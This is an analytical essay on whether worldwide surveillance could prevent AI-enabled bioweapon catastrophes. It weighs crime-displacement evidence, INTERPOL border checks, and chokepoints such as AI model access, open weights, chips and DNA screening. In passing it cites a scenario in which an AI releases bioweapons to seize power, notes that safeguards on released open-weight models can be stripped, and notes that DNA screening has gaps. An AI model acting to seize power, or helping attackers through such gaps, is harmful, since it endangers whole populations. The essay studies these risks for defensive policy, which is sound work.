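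He rejects the "freedom tag", the camera and microphone that everyone would wear in Bostrom's most extreme surveillance scheme, because the authority in charge may itself be the danger. He points out that governments funded risky virus research, which may have started the COVID-19 pandemic. In *My response to AI 2027* he complains that people discussing the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could keep people safe. He would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than try to find and stop every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves").

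This is an alternative to monitoring every country, but Buterin does not oppose all central controls. As a last resort against dangerous AI, *d/acc* suggests chips that would stop working unless international bodies signed a weekly permission. This would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Buterin chose a target below 100 per cent partly to avoid forcing draconian measures on small countries. He evidently thinks incomplete control could still buy valuable time.

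The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that there may be no time to build these defences. If superintelligent AI is only a few years away, governments could not fit filters in most of the world's buildings before it arrived. He replies that the same AI progress could speed up manufacturing and installation. But filters would still have to go into millions of separate buildings, and many owners may see no reason to pay for them. His essay *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes a school of thought that expects AI to bring security problems faster than society can adapt. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he still favours wider defensive capacity.

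### Attacks that could outrun the defences

Unlike a natural disease, a skilled attacker can study a defence and adapt to it before anyone has used it. Esvelt argues that vaccines and drugs will therefore "fail miserably" against a competent attacker who designs around them. Defectors from the Soviet bioweapons programme alleged that it had tried to make plague resistant to antibiotics. A respirator is harder to design around because it blocks particles regardless of what they carry.

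*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* similarly argues that vaccines and antivirals would come too late in the worst cases, and favours the physical defences of protective equipment, air filtration and ultraviolet light. It also argues that prevention and early detection only delay an eventual outbreak. But that delay could give governments time to put the physical defences in place.

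A pathogen with a long silent period could infect most people before anyone put on a mask. In the AI 2027 scenario Buterin was responding to, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons in major cities and later triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin replies that routine genetic sequencing of air or wastewater would probably detect them first. He also says that a serious chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. That risk would not deter the apocalyptic residual, who have no such position to lose.

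Buterin concedes that his biological defences do not cover mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known living things. Human immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which might also persist in soil and dust. People could then catch the disease from their surroundings, so cutting transmission between people would not be enough. Such a weapon might satisfy both premises 1 and 3, and it is the best reason to doubt that defences after release could ever replace prevention.

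### Whether destruction is becoming easier

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that they can do more damage than before with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier.

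Hanson also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of how many people various weapons could kill in ideal conditions. The figures rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons could kill about as many people per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do. A commenter on the post replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build.

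Hanson is right that a frightening example does not establish a trend. If small groups are not gaining destructive power, L may stay so low that universal monitoring would do more harm than good. He also warns that reasoning from extreme scenarios can lead to bad policy, since equally extreme ones might favour less government. But past attacks would be poor evidence about a self-spreading weapon that nobody had yet used successfully, because deaths per attack would stay flat until the first success. Cost per death is also a poor guide to the threat from a pathogen, which copies itself at no expense to the attacker.

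Kelly's claim may already be false if it includes accidents. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, notes that if COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, which is plausible but unproven, then a research accident has killed millions. Two thousand years ago, no single mistake could have spread a new disease around the world so quickly. Like Amodei, Tabarrok expects AI's step-by-step help to increase the risk.

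Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, give some of the evidence that Hanson lacked in 2018. They say synthesising a pathogen now costs less than $100,000 and AI models outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. They expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, because advice and designs can improve as quickly as software, while filters and stockpiles have to be built. This evidence weakens Hanson's objection but doesn't refute it, because it concerns what attackers can obtain rather than how many people they could kill.

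### What containment adds to incomplete monitoring

With an L of 10 and an interception rate of 99 per cent, 95 per cent coverage left the 50-year risk above 99.9 per cent even if nobody relocated. If defences after release contain 99 of every 100 attacks, L falls to 0.1, and the 50-year risk becomes 99 per cent with no monitoring, 26 per cent with 95 per cent coverage and 5 per cent with full coverage. Monitoring most of the world is then very valuable, even though the gap in coverage is as large as before.

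This assumes that each release has an independent chance of escaping containment. But if one pathogen can get past the filters and masks, every attacker who uses it may succeed. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the defences did not work at all against the weapon used, the risk of catastrophe with 95 per cent coverage would be about 33 per cent instead of 26, which is still far below near-certainty.

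Containment can help even more if it means that a catastrophe takes more than one successful attack. Suppose that health services can contain one release in any year, but not two. The table gives the 50-year risk for an L of 0.3, again with an interception rate of 99 per cent.

| Monitoring | One release causes a catastrophe | Only two releases in one year do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% | 85% |
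| 95% coverage, nobody relocates | 59% | 0.8% |
| 95% coverage, 30% relocate with half the chance of success | 95% | 8% |
| 95% coverage, everyone relocates at no cost | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| Full coverage | 14% | 0.02% |

The defences alone leave a risk of 85 per cent, and monitoring alone, at 95 per cent coverage, leaves 59 per cent. Together they reduce the risk to less than 1 per cent if nobody relocates. When successful attacks are rare, the chance of two in the same year is roughly proportional to the square of their yearly rate, so monitoring that makes releases 17 times rarer makes a year with two releases more than 200 times rarer.

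The calculation assumes that attackers act separately. A group that could make one pathogen might make two, or release the same one in so many cities that health services could not cope. Governments would need defences to handle several large outbreaks at once.

If every attacker can relocate freely, the risk remains 85 per cent whether or not the other countries are monitored. The defences still help, because they work against releases from the gap.

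## Whether attackers would use the unmonitored country

The risk from a gap in coverage depends heavily on how many attackers would move there. Premise 2 is that some people would attempt a catastrophic attack whatever the punishment, and premise 4 is that they are already in the gap or can get there. If there are enough such people, some will already live in the gap and could attack even if nobody moved.

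### How many people would try

Nobody knows how many people would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom suggests more than one in a million, which is over 8,000 people today, but he bases this on a general argument rather than data. He says people's characters and circumstances vary so much that for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, a small fraction of people will choose it. The motives he lists include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He also expects the first attack to give other people the idea.

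Bostrom is thinking of bombs that destroy one city each, and some of these motives fit a pandemic badly. An extortionist who has destroyed one city can threaten another, but once a pathogen is spreading, he can no longer offer to prevent the harm. Someone who released a pathogen to take revenge on one country would also kill people in his own. Probably fewer people, then, would be willing to kill billions than to destroy a city. Bostrom similarly thinks that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hold a city's services to ransom, as some hackers have done.

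Mass shootings offer a rough check on Bostrom's figure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists people who might one day cause a global disaster. Besides apocalyptic terrorists and future ecoterrorists, it includes people like school shooters, who simply want to kill as many others as possible before they die. In recent years, the United States has had about half a dozen public shootings a year in which the gunman killed at least four people. At that rate, about 300 people would commit one over 50 years, or roughly one American in a million. The match with Bostrom's figure is partly luck. Many of these gunmen had a grudge against a particular school or workplace, and guns are much easier to get in the United States than in most countries.

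Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. At present, one person would find it far harder than a group to cause a disaster on this scale. They are much less worried about groups, however, because nearly all the members would have to want the disaster, and few ideologies could persuade them. Some groups believe that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin, and some extreme environmentalists think nature would flourish without people. A third possible motive is the view that preventing suffering matters above all else, which could imply that ending all life would be kind, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely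 to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

The need for a team is a good reason to doubt that Bostrom's 8,000 people would produce many serious plots. A city of ten million would have ten of them. Anyone who wanted four partners for the bio-doom project would have to find them among the other residents, and any wrong person they approached could call the police. RISE, a small radical group in Chicago, planned to kill off humanity with germs and repopulate the Earth with its own members. Police arrested its two leaders in 1972 after people inside the group informed on them.

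AI could weaken this protection by doing work for which an attacker would otherwise need partners. The loner in Amodei's example has a chatbot to guide him and does not have to persuade anyone to join him. If one person could carry out the whole attack, the number of willing individuals would matter more than the number of murderous ideologies.

Counting only people who want extinction would also understate the danger. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Achieving any of them could cause more deaths than Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion.

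### Groups that sought such weapons

Bostrom's examples are Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

Aum was a Japanese religious movement. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the group had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. Aum turned to violence after failing to win seats in parliament, and it also looked for a device that could cause earthquakes. In 1993, its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. On 20 March 1995, they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

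Al-Qaeda is a weaker example of the apocalyptic residual. It was willing to kill thousands of civilians, but it had political aims, such as driving American forces out of the Middle East. A pandemic that killed billions would also have killed many of the Muslims it claimed to defend. It might have used a nuclear bomb but rejected a plague it couldn't control.

These cases show that a wealthy, organised group can want to cause a global disaster, so premise 2 is not pure speculation. We cannot infer from them how many groups would try if the weapon were easy to make. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that such groups' ambitions have vastly exceeded their abilities. Some people may never have tried because they knew they would fail.

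### Why the number matters less if one success is enough

People who model the danger have had to assume a figure. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* describes an earlier model in which each person had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a deadly biological agent. Bostrom's figure would give the same rate if one person in a million was willing and a tenth of them acted each year.

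The number of people able to attack can matter as much as the number willing to. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* counts about 180,000 people who wrote at least five scientific publications involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) supposes that each of 180,000 people has a one in a million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilization. Civilization would then have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. If the work cost a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could pay for it, and with the same chance for each of them, civilization would have an even chance of lasting 251 years.

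Suppose instead that each of these 180,000 specialists has a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to the apocalyptic residual. There would then be an 84 per cent chance that none of them did. If a new technology gave everyone the specialists' abilities, the number of people both willing and able to attack would rise, probably from zero, to about 8,000. But this calculation assumes that willingness and skill are unrelated. Someone who wanted to attack might learn the skills to do it, and a group might recruit people who already had them, as Aum did with trained chemists and biologists.

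Once many people are both willing and able, their exact number hardly affects the risk. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of success per year. The risk of at least one success within 50 years is over 99.9 per cent with either 8,000 people or 80, 98 per cent with eight, and 39 per cent with one. Bostrom's estimate could therefore be a hundred times too high without changing the risk much, though the risk would be far lower if there were only one such person, or none.

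The number also determines how much the argument depends on relocation. At one in a million, an unmonitored country of ten million people would contain about ten members of the residual. If they could master the weapon, an attack could happen without anyone moving there. At one in a hundred million, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance that even one such person lived there, so the danger from the gap would come mostly from people arriving from elsewhere.

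### What an attacker needs in order to move

An attacker who wants to escape monitoring has to know that an unmonitored country exists, get there, work there unnoticed and keep his capabilities after the move. If 70 per cent of attackers could meet each requirement, and meeting one did not affect the chance of meeting the others, only 24 per cent would meet all four.

Attackers could probably find an unmonitored country easily if its government had openly refused to join, but a country that had joined and was monitoring badly would be harder to find. They also couldn't be sure that an unmonitored country was free of foreign spies, and a group that suspected spies were there might decide that moving was no safer than staying.

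Aum was able to operate in a second country. In 1993 it bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia. Customs officers found dangerous chemicals in its members' luggage, and a court fined two of them, but the group carried on. Australian police did not find evidence that it had tested sarin on sheep at the station until after the Tokyo attack. If a group could do this in a country with capable police, it might hide even more easily where the police were weak.

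Aum nevertheless made the sarin for its attacks in Japan, where it had its chemists and a purpose-built plant. A group that moves may have to leave its specialists and facilities behind, and it may not find the necessary materials in the unmonitored country. Al-Qaeda had a better refuge after its leaders moved from Sudan to Afghanistan in 1996. The Taliban protected them, so they had little need to hide from the local police. They started work on anthrax there but had not produced a usable weapon when the American-led invasion of late 2001 drove them out.

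So both groups could reach a refuge, but having one did not give either of them a weapon of mass destruction. That is some evidence against the idea that an attacker loses nothing by moving. But Aum had little reason to move its main operation, because the Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. It might have made more use of the sheep station if it had faced close monitoring at home.

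### Whether criminals move when crime gets harder

Criminologists have long studied displacement, in which offenders go elsewhere when a crime becomes harder to commit in one place. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier with measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations yielded 574 observations, each a check for one kind of side effect. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, the benefits spread to places, times or crimes that the measures did not cover.

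The benefits of extra protection may spread beyond the protected area because offenders don't know exactly where it ends. Would-be mass murderers could be similarly unsure where monitoring ends, but a group that planned for a year would have more time to find out than a burglar looking for an open window.

Movement to another place is the most relevant kind of displacement here. A Center for Problem-Oriented Policing table based on the same data reports it in 62 of 272 observations, or 23 per cent. Benefits spread to other places in 100 of the 272, or 37 per cent. Where researchers looked for each change, offenders switched to different targets in 33 per cent of observations and to different methods in 22 per cent.

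These are shares of observations, not of offenders. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether it contained evidence "consistent with" displacement. An evaluation in which two burglars out of a hundred moved could count the same as one in which ninety moved. The risk formula therefore should not use 26 per cent as the share of attackers who relocate, and the figure does not show that the other 74 per cent stayed where they were. Guerette and Bowers report that when displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

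Many of these measures protected small areas that an offender could leave on foot. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a review by Telep and colleagues, covers 43 studies of measures in larger areas. The authors could combine the results of 20 of these studies. On average across the 20, crime fell significantly where the measures applied, and there was no significant overall evidence that crime moved elsewhere or that the benefits spread.

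This makes it unlikely that most criminals move, but a few still might. If three burglars out of a thousand left for another district, the change would be too small to show up in the crime figures, and the police could reasonably ignore it. But three teams capable of bio-doom that moved to an unmonitored country might be the greatest danger in the world.

### From hijacking to kidnapping

Terrorists plan further ahead than most burglars, and there is good evidence that they change their methods. American airports began screening all passengers for weapons in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler analysed international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Terrorists wanted hostages to bargain with, and seizing an aircraft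 was only one way to get them. Stronger defences at embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but left diplomats in greater danger of assassination elsewhere.

Monitoring could greatly help prevent a global catastrophe even if it only made attackers change methods. If it led a cult to give up on a pathogen and build a truck bomb instead, the bomb might kill hundreds of people, but not a billion. The switch would cancel the benefit of monitoring only if the new method could do harm on the same scale.

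Hijackers used gaps in airport security too. In June 1976, four of them boarded an Air France flight during a stop in Athens, where security was lax, and forced it to fly to Entebbe in Uganda. Screening at other airports did not protect the passengers on that flight. Hijackings had still become rarer, because not every would-be hijacker sought out an airport with lax security.

### The INTERPOL border study

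The closest evidence on movement between countries comes from INTERPOL, through which police forces in 190 countries cooperated at the time of the study. In late 2005 it began offering members two systems, MIND and FIND, either of which lets a border officer scan a passport and check it within seconds against lists of suspected terrorists, fugitives and stolen travel documents. Officers without these systems had to leave their posts and type in the passport number, so they usually checked only travellers who behaved suspiciously.

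In *INTERPOL's surveillance network in curbing transnational terrorism*, a draft of their study, Gardeazabal and Sandler (2014) asked whether countries that used the systems suffered fewer transnational attacks, meaning attacks whose perpetrators, victims or targets come from more than one country. They compared 141 countries from 2005 to 2011 and estimated the effect for 2008 to 2011. They counted a country as a user only if it made at least 1,000 searches a year, since many connected countries hardly used the systems.

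Countries that used the systems tended to be richer and more democratic, which could itself have affected the number of attacks. The economists therefore adjusted for income, population and democracy, and used several methods to allow for lasting differences between countries. They also matched each country using the systems in 2008 with a similar one that was not.

Before the matching, the estimated reduction in attacks from using the systems was 19 to 45 per cent, depending on the method and the year. After the matching, the estimate was about 60 per cent for 13 countries with a record of such attacks, and 45 per cent for a broader group of 19 countries that used the systems.

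The main result changed considerably between the draft that Gardeazabal and Sandler presented, *INTERPOL’s MIND/FIND network in curbing transnational terrorism* (2013), and the final journal article, *INTERPOL's Surveillance Network in Curbing Transnational Terrorism* (2015).

| Version | Fewer attacks per year per 100 million people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, December 2013 (for 2008 only) | 0.79 | 39% |
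| Draft, May 2014 (average for 2008–2011) | 1.23 | About 60% |
| Published article, 2015 (average for 2008–2011) | 0.5 | About 30% |

All three versions found that the systems helped the countries that used them. The estimated benefit evidently depends heavily on how the economists did the analysis, and the published estimate of 30 per cent deserves the most weight. The 2013 draft also gave an estimate for each year: 63 per cent in 2008, 56 in 2009, 42 in 2010 and 8 in 2011. The 2011 estimate was too small to distinguish from no effect.

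### Attacks that move to other countries

Some of the systems' apparent benefit may come from attacks that moved to countries without them. Gardeazabal and Sandler describe stopping terrorists from moving between countries as a weakest-link problem, because terrorists look for the least vigilant borders. Suppose two groups of countries would each have had 10 attacks, but border checks in the first group push three of its attacks into the second. The first group then has 7 attacks and the second has 13. Comparing the groups suggests that the checks reduced attacks by 46 per cent, but the total is still 20.

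The economists reply that this problem is less serious than it looks, because it can exaggerate a real effect but can't hide one. That is a fair answer for a government that wants to know whether the checks will protect its own people, but it doesn't show that the checks make the world safer. In the example, the checks protect the countries that use them without preventing any attacks.

There may also be an error in the opposite direction. Many air travellers have to change planes at large airports such as Heathrow or Frankfurt, where checks could stop a terrorist on the way to a country that has no checks of its own. Gardeazabal and Sandler compare this to herd immunity and suggest that far less than universal use might effectively protect every country. The unprotected countries would then have fewer attacks too, so a comparison would understate the checks' benefit. They offer this as a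 possible reason for the low estimate for 2011, when Germany and the United Arab Emirates connected their airports.

The 2013 draft says there is no easy way to tell whether either effect exists or which is larger, although in theory the shared protection should outweigh the other effect as more countries join. The 2014 draft tries to remove the distortion from shared protection by adjusting for changes that affected all countries in the same year. Neither draft measures how many attacks moved.

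That missing number is the most important one for premise 4. A country gains if a terrorist with an ordinary bomb decides to attack somewhere else, but it may gain nothing if the weapon is a self-spreading pathogen, because an outbreak that begins abroad can still reach it. In that case only a fall in the world total would help, and the INTERPOL study doesn't show whether the total fell.

The study gives a reason to think that crossing a border can expose an attacker, including one travelling to an unmonitored country. But the systems recognise only people and documents already on a list, so they would miss a first-time offender with a valid passport. They also work only if somebody uses them. In March 2014, two passengers boarded Malaysia Airlines flight 370 with stolen passports. Malaysia had been connected to FIND since 2007, but nobody had screened the two men.

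### Attackers who need only one success

The crime studies probably underestimate how many people who want to kill billions would try to relocate. A little inconvenience may be enough to stop a burglar, who can make a living in some other way, but someone who would accept exile or death would hardly be put off by the price of a plane ticket. However, an attacker who needs a laboratory and a year of undisturbed work has far more to lose by moving than a burglar, who needs only a few minutes and a crowbar. This makes the attacker less likely to move, and it makes the studies a poor guide to how many attackers would succeed after moving.

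The most capable attackers might be the ones who move. Suppose there are 100 groups. Ten are skilled and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, while each of the other 90 has a chance of one in a thousand. If only the skilled groups relocate and their chance of success stays the same, the tenth of groups that move would account for 92 per cent of the expected successful attacks. The reverse could also happen, because the people most eager to end the world may be too isolated or disturbed to organise a move. We can't tell which is more likely from an average over all offenders.

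Step 6 needs more than a few determined people who can reach the unmonitored country, even though one success is enough for a catastrophe. Unless the people already there make a catastrophe practically certain, nearly all the dangerous attackers must move there and keep nearly all their chance of success. Neither the crime reviews nor the studies of terrorism show relocation on that scale. Aum and Al-Qaeda don't show it either, but these two groups are weak evidence of how others would respond to strict worldwide monitoring, because they never faced it.

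Attackers might also have years to prepare, because a surveillance system would take years to build and governments could hardly keep the work secret. A patient group could move its people and equipment before monitoring began, and would lose much less by relocating than a group that had to flee. We can learn little about this from studies of street lighting and locks, because burglars seldom get years of warning.

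## Whether an AI-enabled attack can be prepared entirely in the unmonitored country

An attacker who reaches an unmonitored country has escaped the police, but may still need something for the weapon that only people elsewhere can supply. Premise 5, that attackers can prepare the whole attack in the unmonitored country, is false if the attack has a chokepoint (a required input that few suppliers provide) and all of those suppliers check who is buying.

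Nuclear weapons are the best example of a weapon that requires materials from outside the unmonitored country. Bostrom notes that only nine states possess them and that, as far as anyone knows, no other group ever has. Several countries, including Somalia, have gone years without an effective government since 1945. Nobody has built an atomic bomb in any of them, because the plutonium and highly enriched uranium were elsewhere.

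Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes" made from glass, metal and a battery. In his account, if a government tried to get rid of these materials instead of watching people, metal would be too useful to give up, old glass would be scattered everywhere, and some people would hide their batteries. With no supplier to control, the government would end up relying on informants and police raids.

### Four kinds of coverage

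Coverage has so far meant the share of potential attacks that people would prepare in monitored territory. But monitors can also follow particular people wherever they go, as border officers do with a list of suspects. They can also watch an activity, such as experiments on dangerous pathogens, or an input, such as synthetic DNA. A virologist who moves to an unmonitored country escapes territorial monitoring, but a DNA company abroad will still see her order.

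Suppose that 5 of 100 potential attacks would come from the unmonitored country, so territorial monitoring covers the other 95. Suppose also that 80 of the 100, including 4 of the 5 from the unmonitored country, require an input whose suppliers check every customer. The supplier checks cover fewer attacks than territorial monitoring does, but they cover 4 of the 5 that it misses, so only one attack avoids both systems.

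The risk formula can account for control of an input by multiplying the remaining rate of attacks by 1 − e, where e is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the control stops, wherever the attackers are. The table gives the 50-year risk of catastrophe if one attack a century would succeed without monitoring and the interception rate is 99 per cent.

| Monitoring of territory | No input control | Input control stops half | Input control stops 90% |
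|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 95% coverage, nobody relocates | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 95% coverage, 30% relocate with half the chance of success | 9.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 95% coverage, everyone relocates at no cost | 39% | 22% | 5% |

In the bottom row, monitoring people does not reduce the risk because all the attackers have moved to the unmonitored country. Controlling the input still reduces the risk from 39 to 5 per cent, so an unmonitored country need not make everyone else's efforts useless, even if every attacker can reach it.

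A single supplier who sells to anybody could undermine input control by bringing e down to zero. An unmonitored country shelters only the attackers inside it, but an unscrupulous supplier can serve attackers all over the world. The weakest-link rule therefore fits suppliers much better than countries, though how well it fits depends on the input.

| Input | Who supplies it | Concentration in 2026 | Can one supplier undo the others' restraint? |
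|---|---|---|---|
| AI model on its developer's servers | A few companies, mostly American | High | Yes, until it restores its safeguards |
| Downloadable AI model | Several developers, mostly Chinese and American | Moderate | Yes, permanently |
| Advanced chips | A few designers and one main manufacturer | Very high | Only slowly, because new factories take years |
| Synthetic DNA | Dozens of companies in many countries | Moderate | Yes, for anyone it will ship to |
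| General laboratory equipment | Many manufacturers and second-hand dealers | Low | Yes, easily |
| Practical skill | Universities, employers and practice | Very low | Yes, by teaching it |
| Time unobserved | The unmonitored country | Not applicable | Yes |

### AI models that stay on their developers' servers

Anyone with an internet connection, even in an unmonitored country, can use a leading AI model. But the strongest models are closed, meaning they run only on computers their developers control, so the developers can refuse requests and block customers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 document on the model's abilities and risks, lists the company's measures to keep the model from helping with biological weapons. These include software that checks conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against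 theft of the model.

Anthropic also lets some customers do more than others. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

A developer may also notice preparation that the local police would miss. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company could have blocked them wherever they were working. Such checks are imperfect, and Anthropic describes the remaining risk of catastrophe as low but not negligible. The checks lose most of their value once attackers can get an equally good model that lacks them.

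### How far downloadable models trail closed ones

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail the closed models that the public can use. For each open-weight model, he calculated the time between the day a closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests and the day the open model's weights became public.

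The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Several earlier flagship releases were between two and six months behind.

Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average delay of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the delay in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so the private ones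 may be the better guide to how useful a model would be to an attacker.

By these figures, even perfect safeguards at closed developers would keep a new ability from attackers for only two to ten months, unless the developers of open models also held it back.

Ergo, a recent example, has the same score as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June with restrictions on some topics. In its assessment, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Less than six months later, anyone could download Ergo. The matching score doesn't prove that Ergo is equally good at biology, because the index combines many abilities and a developer can leave dangerous subjects out of training.

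### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company can withdraw a closed model by switching off access to it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, however, people can copy them and run the model on a computer with no internet connection, as the news site Forkast points out in its coverage of Kimi K3. They can also remove the safeguards quickly. Deleting the original file would not affect the copies, and a government could not find them all without searching private computers everywhere.

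The AI Security Institute describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best open models were still well behind closed models in hacking when K3 appeared. But the released weights stay available however far ahead the closed models move, and an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the task.

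Premise 5 is most plausible for cyberattacks, which people can prepare with a model, a computer and an internet connection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which an open model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. The test required no goods that a customs officer could inspect. However, cyberattacks seem much less likely than pathogens to kill a billion people, so they are probably not the attacks that most need universal monitoring.

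### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Developers of open models can try to remove dangerous abilities before they release them. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, did this with K3.1 Pro by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

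| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Removing the material probably did so little because hacking depends on many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A developer who wanted a model that could program well but not hack would have to separate the two.

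DeepSeek's model made Moonshot's restraint even less effective, because attackers can choose the best open model. The restraint lowered the score of Moonshot's own model on this test by 9.5 percentage points, but it lowered the best score among open models only from 90.5 to 85.7 per cent, so attackers lost at most 4.8 points. They would have lost more if DeepSeek had made a similar cut, so in this case one supplier can undo much of another's restraint.

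Other people might also put the hacking skills back. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, and K3's weights were already public. Another developer with enough chips could give K3 similar training and leave the hacking material in.

Removal may work better for biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi. The models still performed poorly on the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on it. But they could use the information when somebody supplied it in a prompt, so filtering would be less useful against an attacker who already had the right papers.

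### Computing power

Few goods have a more concentrated supply than advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC uses to print the chips' finest patterns. China is developing its own chips, but a new supplier would need years to catch up.

Controlling these companies could limit who trains a leading model, because training takes many thousands of chips. It would do much less to stop a small group from using a model that someone else had trained. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, several times the memory of the largest AI chip, so the group would need to own or rent a server with several chips, as thousands of ordinary businesses do.

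Even the controls on training can be evaded. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia chips that American law restricts. If he is right, a large company gained access to them even though their supply chain is the most concentrated in the industry, and a group that wanted a single server would be much harder to stop.

A shortage of chips might even encourage companies to release their weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. Governments that restrict chips to slow a rival's AI companies should consider whether the restrictions give those companies another reason to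 publish.

### Synthetic DNA

Scientists can send a DNA sequence to a company that makes the DNA and ships it to them. An attacker in an unmonitored country might depend on such a company abroad. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check that the customer is a real scientist with a good reason to want the DNA.

Screening has largely been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, promise to screen and say they account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. At the end of 2025, American law still did not require screening. A government framework from 2024 told scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screened, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025, a presidential order gave officials 90 days to replace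 the framework, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance, issued in 2024, is voluntary too. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

The figure of 80 per cent measures companies' capacity, so it does not show how easily an attacker could avoid screening. A weapon might need only a tiny fraction of the DNA the industry sells in a day. If one company in the other 20 per cent ships abroad without screening orders, any attacker who knows about it can buy there, and screening might stop almost no determined attackers. Attackers can use such a supplier more easily than an unmonitored country, because ordering a parcel is far easier than moving a laboratory.

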